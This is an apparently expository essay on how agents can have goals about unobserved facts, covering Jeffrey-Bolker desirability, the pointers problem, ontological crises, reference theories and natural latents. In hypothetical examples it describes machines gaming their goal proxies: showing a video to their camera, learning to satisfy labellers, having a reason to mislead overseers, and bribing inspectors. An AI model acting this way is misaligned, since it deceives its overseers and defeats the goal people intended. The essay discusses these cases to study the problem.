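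Adding b makes the machine act as if it cares about the hospital, but a fixed b only assigns a value to stopping. If the hospital closed, the machine would still run itself to destruction for the same b. We can improve on this by letting the utility depend on the history. Histories in which the machine is told that the hospital has closed could get no bonus, and all others the full b. The bodyguard could likewise assign 0.9 to being shot next to the door and 0.3 to being shot in the middle of the room, which would give the right choice in both places.

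The utilities would still not depend on what happens after the agent stops. Two programs could print the same history up to the moment the bullets hit and then print nothing more, while one goes on to compute the person's escape and the other the person's death. A utility function over histories must give both the same value. At best, that value is an average over the two outcomes, as u′ averaged over the child's living and dying.

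In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) doubts that AIXI can represent a world without itself. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that describe what causes its inputs, so a program that halts seems to predict the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. A commenter replied that the programs can model whole universes, including times when the agent is absent. A hypothesis can therefore include such a world, but AIXI's usual goal doesn't depend on it. As Mennen (2012) objects in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, AIXI can optimise only its input, not the parts of the world it can't observe.

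The remedy is a utility function that takes the modelled world as its input, as Hibbard's does. The robot bodyguard's utility would then depend on whether the person lives in the part of the model that covers the time after the robot is destroyed. AIXI's programs may not include that part, however. Wyeth points out that an accurate program can save work by computing only what AIXI will perceive, so it may compute nothing after the last observation. A designer who wants the robot to care about the person's later life has to make sure that the robot's model includes that life.

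### Desires about the time after death

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If he was right, nothing that happens after Alice's death can be good or bad for her. But whether an event benefits her is a different question from whether it fulfils her desire. Suppose she leaves money for nets in her will and dies, and the child lives. On the view Farokhi Kakesh defends, the child's survival fulfils her desire that the child live, even though she is dead.

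Derek Parfit separated the two questions with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger recovers without your knowing. Your desire has been fulfilled, but Parfit found it implausible that the recovery makes your life go better. Someone can therefore accept Epicurus's conclusion about benefit and still think events after a person's death can fulfil that person's desires.

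Alice is dead by the time the child is safe, so a critic might ask when her desire is fulfilled. George Pitcher answered a similar question about harm in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). If the world ended during the next president's term, that would make it true now that the current president is the second-to-last, without anything having to travel back in time. In the same way, the child's survival can make it true of the living Alice that what she wanted was going to happen. Some people may find this a strained use of "fulfilled".

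People who believe that the dead can have no fulfilled desires can still agree that Alice's desire guided her, because she is alive when she signs the will and chooses with the credences and utilities she has then. Epicurus left a will that provided for his school and for the children of his friend Metrodorus, and Cicero accused him of inconsistency. The charge has some force because Epicurus made his own pleasure the goal of life, but it has no force against someone who simply wants the children looked after, even if that person also believes that the dead can have no fulfilled desires.

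A desire can also be fulfilled without guiding any of the agent's choices. If Alice had hoped all her life for a malaria vaccine but could do nothing to bring one about, a vaccine invented after her death would still fulfill her desire.

Alice can't correct a mistake after she dies. If she writes "buy nets" in her will, her executor may have to go on buying them even after learning that the clinic would save more children. She can avoid this by telling the executor to spend the money on whatever gives the children the best chance of living, so that someone who can still learn makes the choice.

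## Goals about facts that cannot be computed

Alice may never learn whether the child lived, but a visitor to the village could find out. Some facts are harder to settle. Suppose somebody hopes that humanity will one day receive a message from another civilisation. If a message arrives, the question is settled, but no amount of waiting can show that one never will. Whether a computer program will ever halt is a similar question, and on one view of utility, an agent cannot have goals about either.

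### Utility as a function of whole worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a view called "reductive utility" in order to reject it. The view has three parts:

- A possible world is a complete physical description of the universe.
- A rational agent's utility function gives every such world a number.
- The function is computable, which means that a program could work out the number for any world as accurately as one likes.

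Demski doesn't know of anyone who has defended the whole view in writing, but another alignment researcher has said something close to it in conversation. The case for computability resembles the sceptical argument about Alice. An agent has to use its utility function to make choices, so it seems the agent must be able to compute that function. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a brain or program to have preferences it couldn't compute.

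In Demski's counterexample, an agent may press a button on any day. Let the utility be 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. (Demski uses 10 and −10, but the argument is the same.) We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day.

Suppose a program could calculate this utility to within 0.4. Given the string of all zeros, whose utility is 0, it would have to print a number no higher than 0.4 after reading a finite number of digits, say the first thousand. If the string instead had a thousand zeros followed by a 1, the program would read the same thousand digits and print the same number. But the utility of that string is 1, so the number would have to be at least 0.6. Therefore no program can calculate this utility to within 0.4.

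A utility function is therefore computable only if later digits matter less and less. If pressing the button on day n were worth 1/2ⁿ, a program could read the first ten digits, find no press, and output 0 with an error of less than 0.001. A person's hope for a message from another civilisation fits this pattern only if they would care less about the message the later it came.

A defender of reductive utility could conclude that nobody can rationally have such a goal. One commenter on Demski's essay objected that although computable goals may be easier to pursue, this is no evidence about what anyone wants. The commenter described a machine that could be built today, which runs a program and pays its owner in cryptocurrency if the program ever halts. Another commenter replied that the payment does the owner no good if the owner dies first. That is a fair reply if the owner wants to spend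 the money, but if the machine pays a hospital instead, the owner can want the program to halt however long it takes.

### Desirability without worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who presented it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved its main theorem soon afterwards. In their theory, agents have credences and desires about the same things, which are propositions such as "it rains" or "the child lives". Actions are propositions too, but ones that the agent can make true. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is an average, which Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes as

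Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

Suppose Alice thinks that nets are three times as likely to reach the village before the rainy season as after it starts. Let A be "Alice pays for nets and they arrive in time", with a desirability of 0.8, and let B be "Alice pays for nets and they arrive late", with a desirability of 0.4. "Alice pays for nets" is the same as "A or B", so its desirability is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.7. If she learned that the nets were equally likely to arrive in time or late, the desirability of paying for them would fall to 0.6.

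The 0.8 is also an average, since the child might live or die even if the nets arrive in time. Alice could divide A further, by whether the child sleeps under a net or whether the net has a hole. In Savage's theory, the dividing ends at fully specified outcomes that have a basic utility, and expected utility is a separate quantity calculated from them. Jeffrey's theory has only desirabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the more detailed propositions can themselves be uncertain prospects. Bolker's theorem assumes that one can always divide a proposition further, such as by how a coin would land. Jeffrey's theory therefore doesn't need complete descriptions of the world, and an agent never has to evaluate one.

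Jeffrey's agents don't have to want good news, though his other name for desirability, "news value", may suggest that they do. For Alice, "a note arrives reporting success" has a desirability of only 0.2, the same as Letter, while "the child lives" has a desirability of 1.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives another reason to prefer propositions. Savage's method requires preferences among acts that pair every circumstance with every result, such as an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agents have to rank only the propositions they consider possible.

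Bolker's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among propositions meet certain requirements, some set of credences and desirabilities fits them. The main requirement is that "A or B" never ranks above both A and B, or below both. For example, someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "I visit one or the other" in between. A further requirement, which in effect tests whether two propositions are equally probable, is less intuitive, and Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

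More than one set of credences can fit the same preferences. Suppose another donor wants exactly what Alice wants, but always gives the child four times the odds of survival that she does. This donor's values for Nets, Clinic and Letter are about 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, compared with Alice's 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying all the odds by four doesn't change their order, so the donors rank every proposition the same way, even if, before either has chosen, Alice thinks the child will probably die and the other donor thinks the child will probably live. Economists who want to infer people's beliefs from their choices dislike this result. The philosopher James Joyce thinks we should expect it, because reasonable conditions on preferences alone shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs.

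### Choosing without evaluating a world

To decide whether to press the button, an agent needs only a credence that it will ever press it. Demski imagines an agent that starts with a credence of 1/4 that it will press the button on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. If n days go by without a press, its credence that it will still press the button is

1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

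This credence falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two days and about 1/1,000 after ten. Since a press is worth 1 at any time, these credences are also the agent's expected utilities. On the first morning, pressing the button has a desirability of 1 and waiting has 1/3, so the agent presses it. The agent can calculate all these numbers exactly, although no program could calculate the utility function.

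The example counters the argument that an agent must be able to calculate its utility function in order to use it. A commenter similarly argued that a general can judge that some actions would improve the chances of winning a war without being able to calculate those chances. Demski replied that someone could still defend the computability requirement by asking where such judgements come from. Game-playing programs like AlphaGo learn them from feedback, which requires something to compute who won. An agent that learned only this way would have trouble with the button, because it would never receive the result "never pressed".

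Demski doesn't think Jeffrey's theory is enough, because keeping a large set of credences and desirabilities consistent can take an enormous amount of calculation. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The credences are like prices in a market where traders look for bets that are sure to make money. The agent may revise its estimates in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit. Utility becomes another uncertain quantity with a price, and the agent doesn't need a function that takes whole worlds as input.

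Such an agent might still never press the button. If each day's delay brings a small benefit, it may wait because it is confident that it will press the button tomorrow, and then reason the same way every day. Demski concedes that its beliefs could remain coherent, because no finite period of waiting contradicts the belief that it will eventually press the button. People watching the agent would presumably want to tell it to press the button, but Demski leaves open how they could teach it to avoid this mistake.

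### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy finds utility functions like the button's strange and poorly motivated. They are discontinuous, which means two worlds can match for any finite number of days and still differ greatly in utility. As a result, an agent may have no best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing it a day later is always better, but never pressing it is the worst choice. A continuous utility function would guarantee a best policy, at least if the agent had a finite number of options each day.

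Demski replies that an agent can aim to limit its losses instead of looking for a perfect policy. In this example, it could press the button on day 10 and get within 0.001 of anything it could have achieved. Demski admits that such limits are harder to establish for utility than for beliefs. The reply works here because we know what a press on each day is worth, but it would be less useful to an agent that couldn't tell how far it was from the best result.

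Kosoy describes a case of that kind in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. At the beginning of time, repeated coin tosses determine the code of a random program. Something then presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of a press on any particular day, because a program can read at most n digits of its code in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to run. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute that number to arbitrary precision.

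To see why, suppose someone knew the first 100 binary digits of the constant. They could run all programs side by side until the ones that had halted accounted for that much probability. Any program of up to 100 digits that was still running could never halt, because halting would push the total too high. The same method would work for any number of digits, so a program that could compute the constant could also determine which programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

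An agent might have to choose between this gamble and a fair coin toss, each of which pays 1 if it succeeds. If a random program has more than an even chance of halting, the agent will discover this by running programs for long enough, but if the chance is less than even, running programs will never confirm it.

Demski traces such difficulties to a standard rule of probability, which requires the credence that the button is ever pressed to equal the sum of the credences for each day. An agent that can check only a finite number of its beliefs can't enforce this rule, and Demski would drop it. The agent could then start with a credence of 0.4, for example, and revise it as more programs halted or it found proofs that others never would. Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem.

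Kosoy's example shows that replacing worlds with propositions doesn't always give an agent numbers it can compute. But the difficulty comes from the credence rather than the desire, since someone who didn't care about the button would have just as much trouble working out how likely a press was. An agent can want a press without knowing this probability, and if it had the chance to press the button itself, it would know to press it.

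The two also disagree about which preferences a theory should cover. Kosoy would rather understand computable utility functions thoroughly before generalising. Demski wants to allow every preference that a rational agent could have, so that the theory doesn't exclude something people care about. Demski suspects this broader approach will eventually help prove that agents can learn to do well, but admits to having done nothing to test the idea.

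They agree that Alice's goal shouldn't be a function of the positions of particles, since she would then have to replace it whenever her theory of physics changed. Kosoy objects that Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how observations change their desirability. Kosoy would keep the utility function but define it using the agent's own concepts, such as a rough model of what a person is.

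Demski doubts that this works for every human value. People may value beautiful things whether or not anyone sees them, and it is unclear what concepts that value depends on. Kosoy can make sense of valuing wild nature, but not of valuing beautiful "things" in general without an account of what a thing is. Neither objects to valuing beauty on the grounds that no one would see it.

Kosoy's own proposal, developed with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps the utility function but applies it to the computations that the universe carries out. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains that the universe computes 7 × 9 if anything physical depends on the answer, as when somebody arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. On this view a person's experiences are a much larger computation, and an agent can value them without observing the person. "Infra-Bayesian" means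 that the agent considers a set of probability distributions, without treating any as more likely than another, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. One awkward consequence of the theory, called the monotonicity principle, is that carrying out an additional computation can never make things worse. According to *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, the agent must therefore act as if no event had negative value, which conflicts with the intuition that it is bad to create people who suffer. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Ogren proposes new definitions that avoid the principle.

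### Goals as models of a desired world

Demski and Kosoy both describe goals with numbers, attached either to propositions or to worlds. Ngo (2026) suggests in *On Goal-Models* that a goal is more like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together but be unable to say whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than an 80% chance of another. A utility function determines the answer to every such comparison. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep". Heל calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they typically score every possible world by a few simple features.

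An agent with a goal-model can act by repeatedly reducing the difference between the world and the model. Ngo compares this to a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A high-school student who wants to run a large company must first choose among plans by how likely they are to succeed. Ngo calls the whole idea inchoate because it is not yet clear what a world-model is.

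One commenter offered the decision transformer as a simple working example. Researchers train a model to predict recorded games, condition it on the player winning, and have it play the move it predicts. The system plays reasonably well without a utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

Alice cannot steer this way because she gets no reports. A detailed picture of the child alive and well may describe what she wants better than the number 1 does. But she would be aiming at that picture whether she chose Nets or Clinic, so she still needs her credences to choose between them.

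## What decides which facts a goal refers to

Alice's picture of a living child would fit many children, but she has a particular child in mind, and the input to her utility function is a variable for whether that child lives. A sceptic who accepts everything so far about how she uses this variable can still ask what makes it stand for one child in one village, rather than a different child, an entry in somebody's records or nothing at all. The variable's name can't be the answer, because her decision procedure would run exactly as before if we renamed it "x17".

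### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth observes that the latent variables in our models feel like real things we can find out about, rather than parts of a model. In that sense they are pointers to the world. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. In a few other worlds, news photographs show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the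 news.

The system has confused the person's estimate of how good a world is with how good they would actually find it. It could avoid misleading pictures by listing its possible actions and asking the person to rank them. But the person would have to predict all the consequences of each action, which nobody has the time or knowledge to do. Wentworth also points out that describing the mistake as a confusion between an estimate and the real value assumes an answer to the pointers problem, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is something it is an estimate of.

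A goal about ghosts may not refer to any facts. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as their being happy or unhappy. This is why Wentworth regards talk of values "actually being satisfied" as a type error. Anyone who tries to help the believer by using the believer's model will share its mistakes, but a more accurate model may have no variable for what the believer cares about.

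Wentworth doesn't think every latent variable is like this. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells you about others. The statistician Brian Everitt made a stronger claim in 1984 about factor analysis, which explains the correlations between people's test scores by a few hidden factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his view that latent variables are never anything beyond what the model specifies. On this view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. Everitt may be right about a factor that researchers introduced to summarise scores, but his view is much less plausible about a child, who would exist even if nobody had a model of her.

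The expected-utility formula can still be used when the believer doubts that ghosts exist, if the goal is conditional on their existence. Suppose the believer gives happy ghosts a utility of 1, unhappy ghosts −1, and a world without ghosts 0. With a credence of 0.5 in ghosts, the believer might go to some trouble to please them. With a credence of one in a million, the believer can keep the same goal, but it will hardly affect any choice. This works less well for someone whose whole morality is based on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If that person stops believing in ghosts, nearly everything they might do will have the same expected utility, and they will have to decide whether something in their new picture of the world, such as their living relatives, deserves the concern they had for the ghosts.

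### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on how atoms move, so the function no longer has an input if the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms. The agent could avoid this problem by having goals only about its own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the environment, and the agent's inputs are only a proxy for those changes.

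De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, the new utility function is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. The third column of the table gives its new utilities. The last column shows what the same translation would do to a different goal, which gave the four old places utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

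| New place | Old place it corresponds to | Utility for reaching the right end | Utility for being far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc found this translation with a computer search for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Suppose the agent is at new place 4 and moves right. The new model puts it at new place 5. The route through the old model ends there too, because new place 4 translates to old place 3, moving right leads to old place 4, and old place 4 translates back to new place 5. The two routes agree less well in the middle of the corridor. From new place 2, a step to the right leads to new place 3, but the route through the old model gives new place 3 a probability of only 0.28 and new place 4 a probability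 of 0.72. The search minimises the total of these discrepancies and those in what the agent would see.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it becomes impractical to compute for large ones. It also matches states only by their structure, deliberately ignoring their labels. This is sensible for learned models, whose labels may mean nothing to us, but it can fail badly when the goal concerns something the agent never sees.

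De Blanc's criterion can't choose between two translations in the case of the donor who ships medicine to an island and never hears back. Both translate between two copies of the donor's model. One matches health with health, while the other swaps health with illness and also swaps the hypotheses "A is the good medicine" and "B is the good medicine". Under the first hypothesis, sending A makes the patient well. After the swap, sending A makes the patient ill, which is what the second hypothesis predicts. The donor observes nothing in either case, so both translations preserve every prediction. A donor who adopted the second translation would start trying to make the patient ill. Real donors know more about health, such as that healthy people get up and go to work, and this extra knowledge would rule out the swap.

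In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy objects that the essay treats each person as having one fixed model, although people learn. Kosoy suggests giving an agent a loose "ontological model" that contains the things it cares about but leaves open much of how they behave. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map into this loose model, and a state in the hypothesis gets the reward of the state it maps to. Alice could then give up the theory that bad air causes malaria and accept that a parasite does, without changing what counts as the child living. But the loose model can never change, so the agent would still have a problem if the world did not fit it.

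### Learning a goal from labelled examples

Designers face another version of the pointers problem when they know what they want but can't find it in a machine's model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses a machine that is supposed to maximise diamonds. We might know exactly what diamonds are in our universe and still not know which part of the machine's model represents them. An obvious solution is to show the machine examples of diamonds and let it find the right variable itself.

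Demski examines this solution in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, using the bridge-building machine that could satisfy its goal by playing a video to its camera. Its designers could add negative examples of someone putting a television in front of the camera, but they can't anticipate every trick. Demski therefore considers a machine that first learns a model of the physical world, then learns which states of that model people label as bridge-building. Such a machine might reject an unfamiliar trick for the right reason, which is that nobody built a bridge. It could also survive an ontological crisis, because it could relearn the category from the original examples whenever its model changed.

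The difficulty is that people had to label the examples. The machine's model of the physical world includes those people, so it could also learn the category "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this machine". This category fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does, and better wherever the labellers made a mistake.

Suppose we train a machine to care about children's survival using the records of inspectors who visit villages.

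| Situation | The child lives | An inspector records that the child lives | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report of survival | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Correct report of a death | No | No | Negative |
| Mistaken report of survival | No | Yes | Positive |
| Nobody visits | Yes | No | None |

The last two rows distinguish the goals. The third favours the wrong one, and the fourth can't appear in the training data, since a case that nobody inspected has no label. More negative examples won't help, because teaching the machine not to care about records would require a case that an inspector recorded as a survival but that had a negative label. The record is the label, though, and as Demski notes, one can't label an example both positive and negative. The examples therefore can't teach a goal about a child whom nobody will ever visit.

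A preference for simple goals might still favour the right one, because "the child lives" seems simpler than "an inspector records that the child lives". But mistakes in the records can outweigh this advantage. If inspectors made 3 mistakes in 500 cases, the simpler goal fits the data only with a list of exceptions. There are about 21 million ways to choose 3 cases out of 500, so the list takes about 24 bits. If mentioning the inspector takes fewer bits, the wrong goal gives the shorter account of the data. More accurate labels would help, but the error rate would have to keep falling as the number of cases grew.

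Demski tentatively proposes that people judge the machine's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything, which would rule out the category "situations that people labelled during training". The machine could still learn "whatever people would approve of if someone described it to them", which is closer to the intended goal but would still give the machine a reason to mislead them. People would also have to understand the machine's hypotheses, and Demski regards explaining a learned model to them as a serious problem of its own.

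### When every hypothesis is false

So far we have assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose we give AIXI a utility function that takes the internal states of its programs as input. If one of those programs is the true environment, AIXI will come to rely on programs that make the same predictions as that one, and can look for the child in their states. But a world that contains AIXI, or anything as complex as AIXI, may be too complex for any program on its list to describe. AIXI will still predict its observations about as well as the best program can, but it selects programs for how well they predict observations, so they need not be accurate about anything else.

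A machine whose only contact with the world is a letterbox could have two programs for predicting the letters it receives. The first predicts every letter correctly but does not represent any villages. The second represents villages, with roughly the right number of children in them, but gets one letter in a hundred wrong. As letters arrive, the machine will come to rely on the first program, and a utility function about children will then have nothing to evaluate. The example shows that a model's errors in prediction can be unrelated to the errors it causes in utility, so keeping the former small does not necessarily keep the latter small.

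The objection is serious for designers who want a guarantee, but less so as an argument against having goals about the world, because no person has a completely true hypothesis about the universe either. Doctors wanted patients to recover long before they knew about bacteria, and some patients did recover. A model can therefore be false as a whole and still contain a variable that stands for something real. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a variable stand for something.

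### Causes outside the head

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have had the same experiences and said the same things about "water". Putnam argued that the person on Earth was still talking about H₂O and their double about XYZ, because each had learned the word from the liquid around them. On this view, known as externalism, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names, in which a name is passed from speaker to speaker and still refers to the person it was first given to, even if the people using it now have false beliefs about that person.

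To apply this to Alice, suppose she learned of the child from a charity's leaflet. On Twin Earth, her double reads an identical leaflet with a photograph of an identical-looking child. The two women have the same internal state and both pay for nets, but each wants the child in her own photograph to live. Even if the charity printed the wrong name and age, Alice's goal is still about the child who was photographed.

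Externalism answers the sceptical argument directly, because an externalist can accept that Alice's internal state determines what she does while denying that it determines what her goal is about. The sceptic needs both claims to conclude that her goal can only be about something in her head. Externalism also explains what is wrong with the translation that swapped health and illness on the island. The donor learned the word "healthy" from healthy people, so a translation that matches it with illness is mistaken even though every prediction it gives is correct.

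A causal account must still specify which cause a goal refers to. The child caused the photograph, the photograph caused the picture in the leaflet, and the leaflet caused Alice's thought, so the account must explain why her thought refers to the child rather than the leaflet. The same problem arises for the bridge-building machine, because the label is a more immediate cause of what the machine learned than the bridge is. If creaking floors and bad light cause people to talk about ghosts, a crude causal theory also implies that someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants floors to be happy. Defenders can require the cause to be the right kind of thing, in which case "ghost" refers to nothing, but they then need to explain what makes a kind the right one.

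### What a representation is for

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed in the 1980s, what a mental state represents depends on its biological function. When a small dark object moves past a frog, something in the frog's brain responds and the frog snaps at the object. Responding this way helped the frog's ancestors survive because the objects were usually food. On one version of the theory, the brain response therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

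This gives a reason to choose the child over the leaflet. The ability to keep track of particular people presumably helped our ancestors look after their relatives and friends because it tracked the people themselves and not pictures of them. If Alice's thoughts about the child use that ability, their function is to keep track of the child. Nobody's ancestors gained anything by keeping track of real ghosts, so the concept of a ghost can't refer to ghosts in this way. But someone can build it from other concepts, such as a person, death and being present in a room, which have functions of their own. The believer's goal is then meaningful because it specifies what would count as a happy ghost, even though none exists.

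A representation's function doesn't always settle what it represents. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were also small, dark and moving, so we could equally say that the frog's response represents small, dark, moving things. Labelled examples create the same ambiguity, and the machine's training history may support the wrong answer. If training plays the role of natural selection for a machine, it favoured agreement with the inspectors' records, including their three mistakes. We could instead say that a machine's representations have the functions its designers intended, as we do for a fuel gauge. But then a machine that bribed inspectors would count as having the goal of saving children and malfunctioning, which would do little to help us predict its behaviour.

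Making goals depend on history also has the strange consequence that two physically identical agents can have different goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of him. A copy of Alice made this way would pay for the nets and explain why in the same words as Alice. But it would have no evolutionary history and would never have seen the leaflet, so on both the causal and the functional accounts it would have no goal about the child. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. The example is a weaker objection to the claim that Alice herself has such a goal, because she has the history that her copy lacks.

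### Variables that good models share

Causes and functions connect one agent's variable to the world. Another approach is to ask when different agents are bound to have the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain how those parts are connected. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

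- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately natural. We can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the exact motion of the molecules in a distant portion.

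The child's survival could be natural too. Let X₁ be what her mother would tell a visitor next year and X₂ be her school's attendance register. Suppose either one would be enough to determine whether the child is alive, and her survival is the only connection between them. Now suppose a doctor models the same village with a different variable, perhaps a long description of the child's organs, that also explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell implies that the doctor's variable must determine whether the child is alive.

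To see why, suppose some value of the doctor's variable left open whether the child is alive. Given that value, the mother might report that the child is alive, and the register might show that she is dead. The doctor's variable explains the whole connection between the report and the register, so they are independent given its value, and there would be some chance of both happening together. But the mother's report always matches the register, so every value of the doctor's variable must settle whether the child is alive.

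The conditions are also necessary for this guarantee. The doctor can use the mother's account as a latent variable, because once you know the account there is nothing left to learn about it. Alice's variable can then be a function of the doctor's only if it can be worked out from the mother's account alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work out Alice's variable from the register alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

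Alice doesn't have to see the account or the register for any of this to hold. She only needs a model that makes predictions about them. Strictly, the theorem also requires her and the doctor to make the same predictions, and they may not. Her credence that the child will live after she pays for nets is 0.7, but the doctor might know that the true chance is 0.4. This difference doesn't matter in the exact case, because the proof uses only the fact that the mother and the register never disagree, which the doctor can accept while being less hopeful about the child.

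Real mothers and registers are sometimes wrong, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem that allows for error. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another thousand tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

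With a credence of 0.7 in the child's survival, Alice starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The guarantee she gets depends heavily on how reliable the sources are:

| How often each source is right | Uncertainty left after one source | Most uncertainty another model's variable can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 90% | 0.43 bits | 0.85 bits |

Two sources that are each right nine times out of ten therefore guarantee almost nothing.

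Natural latents also have a weaker definition. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, and vice versa, but you still don't know exactly how warm the room is. The temperature meets only the weaker definition. The coarser variable "warm enough to fog the mirror" meets both. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a variable approximately meets the weaker definition, some variable approximately meets the stronger one.

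In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that relied on an incorrect earlier result. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the mistake and proves a replacement using a different measure of error. A year after the failed proof, Lorell used language models to prove the conjecture for two variables with finitely many values, and checked the proof in the programming language Lean. It shows that the total error under the stronger definition is at most 1,771 times the total under the weaker one. Others soon reduced that number to 96. If the weak error is 0.001 bits, the first bound allows an error of almost 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no question, while the second allows about 0.1. The mistake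 never affected the theorem about Alice and the doctor, which uses only the stronger definition.

These theorems don't show that minds will actually use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that they do. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts, and different neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But babies all have human brains, and many of these networks learned from things that people wrote or photographed, so neither case is much evidence about minds very different from ours. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same abstractions. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, argues that the literature has too few precise examples and doesn't connect the mathematics carefully enough to different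 kinds of concept. Even *The Plan*, a progress report on this research, describes natural latents as only a first foothold on the problem.

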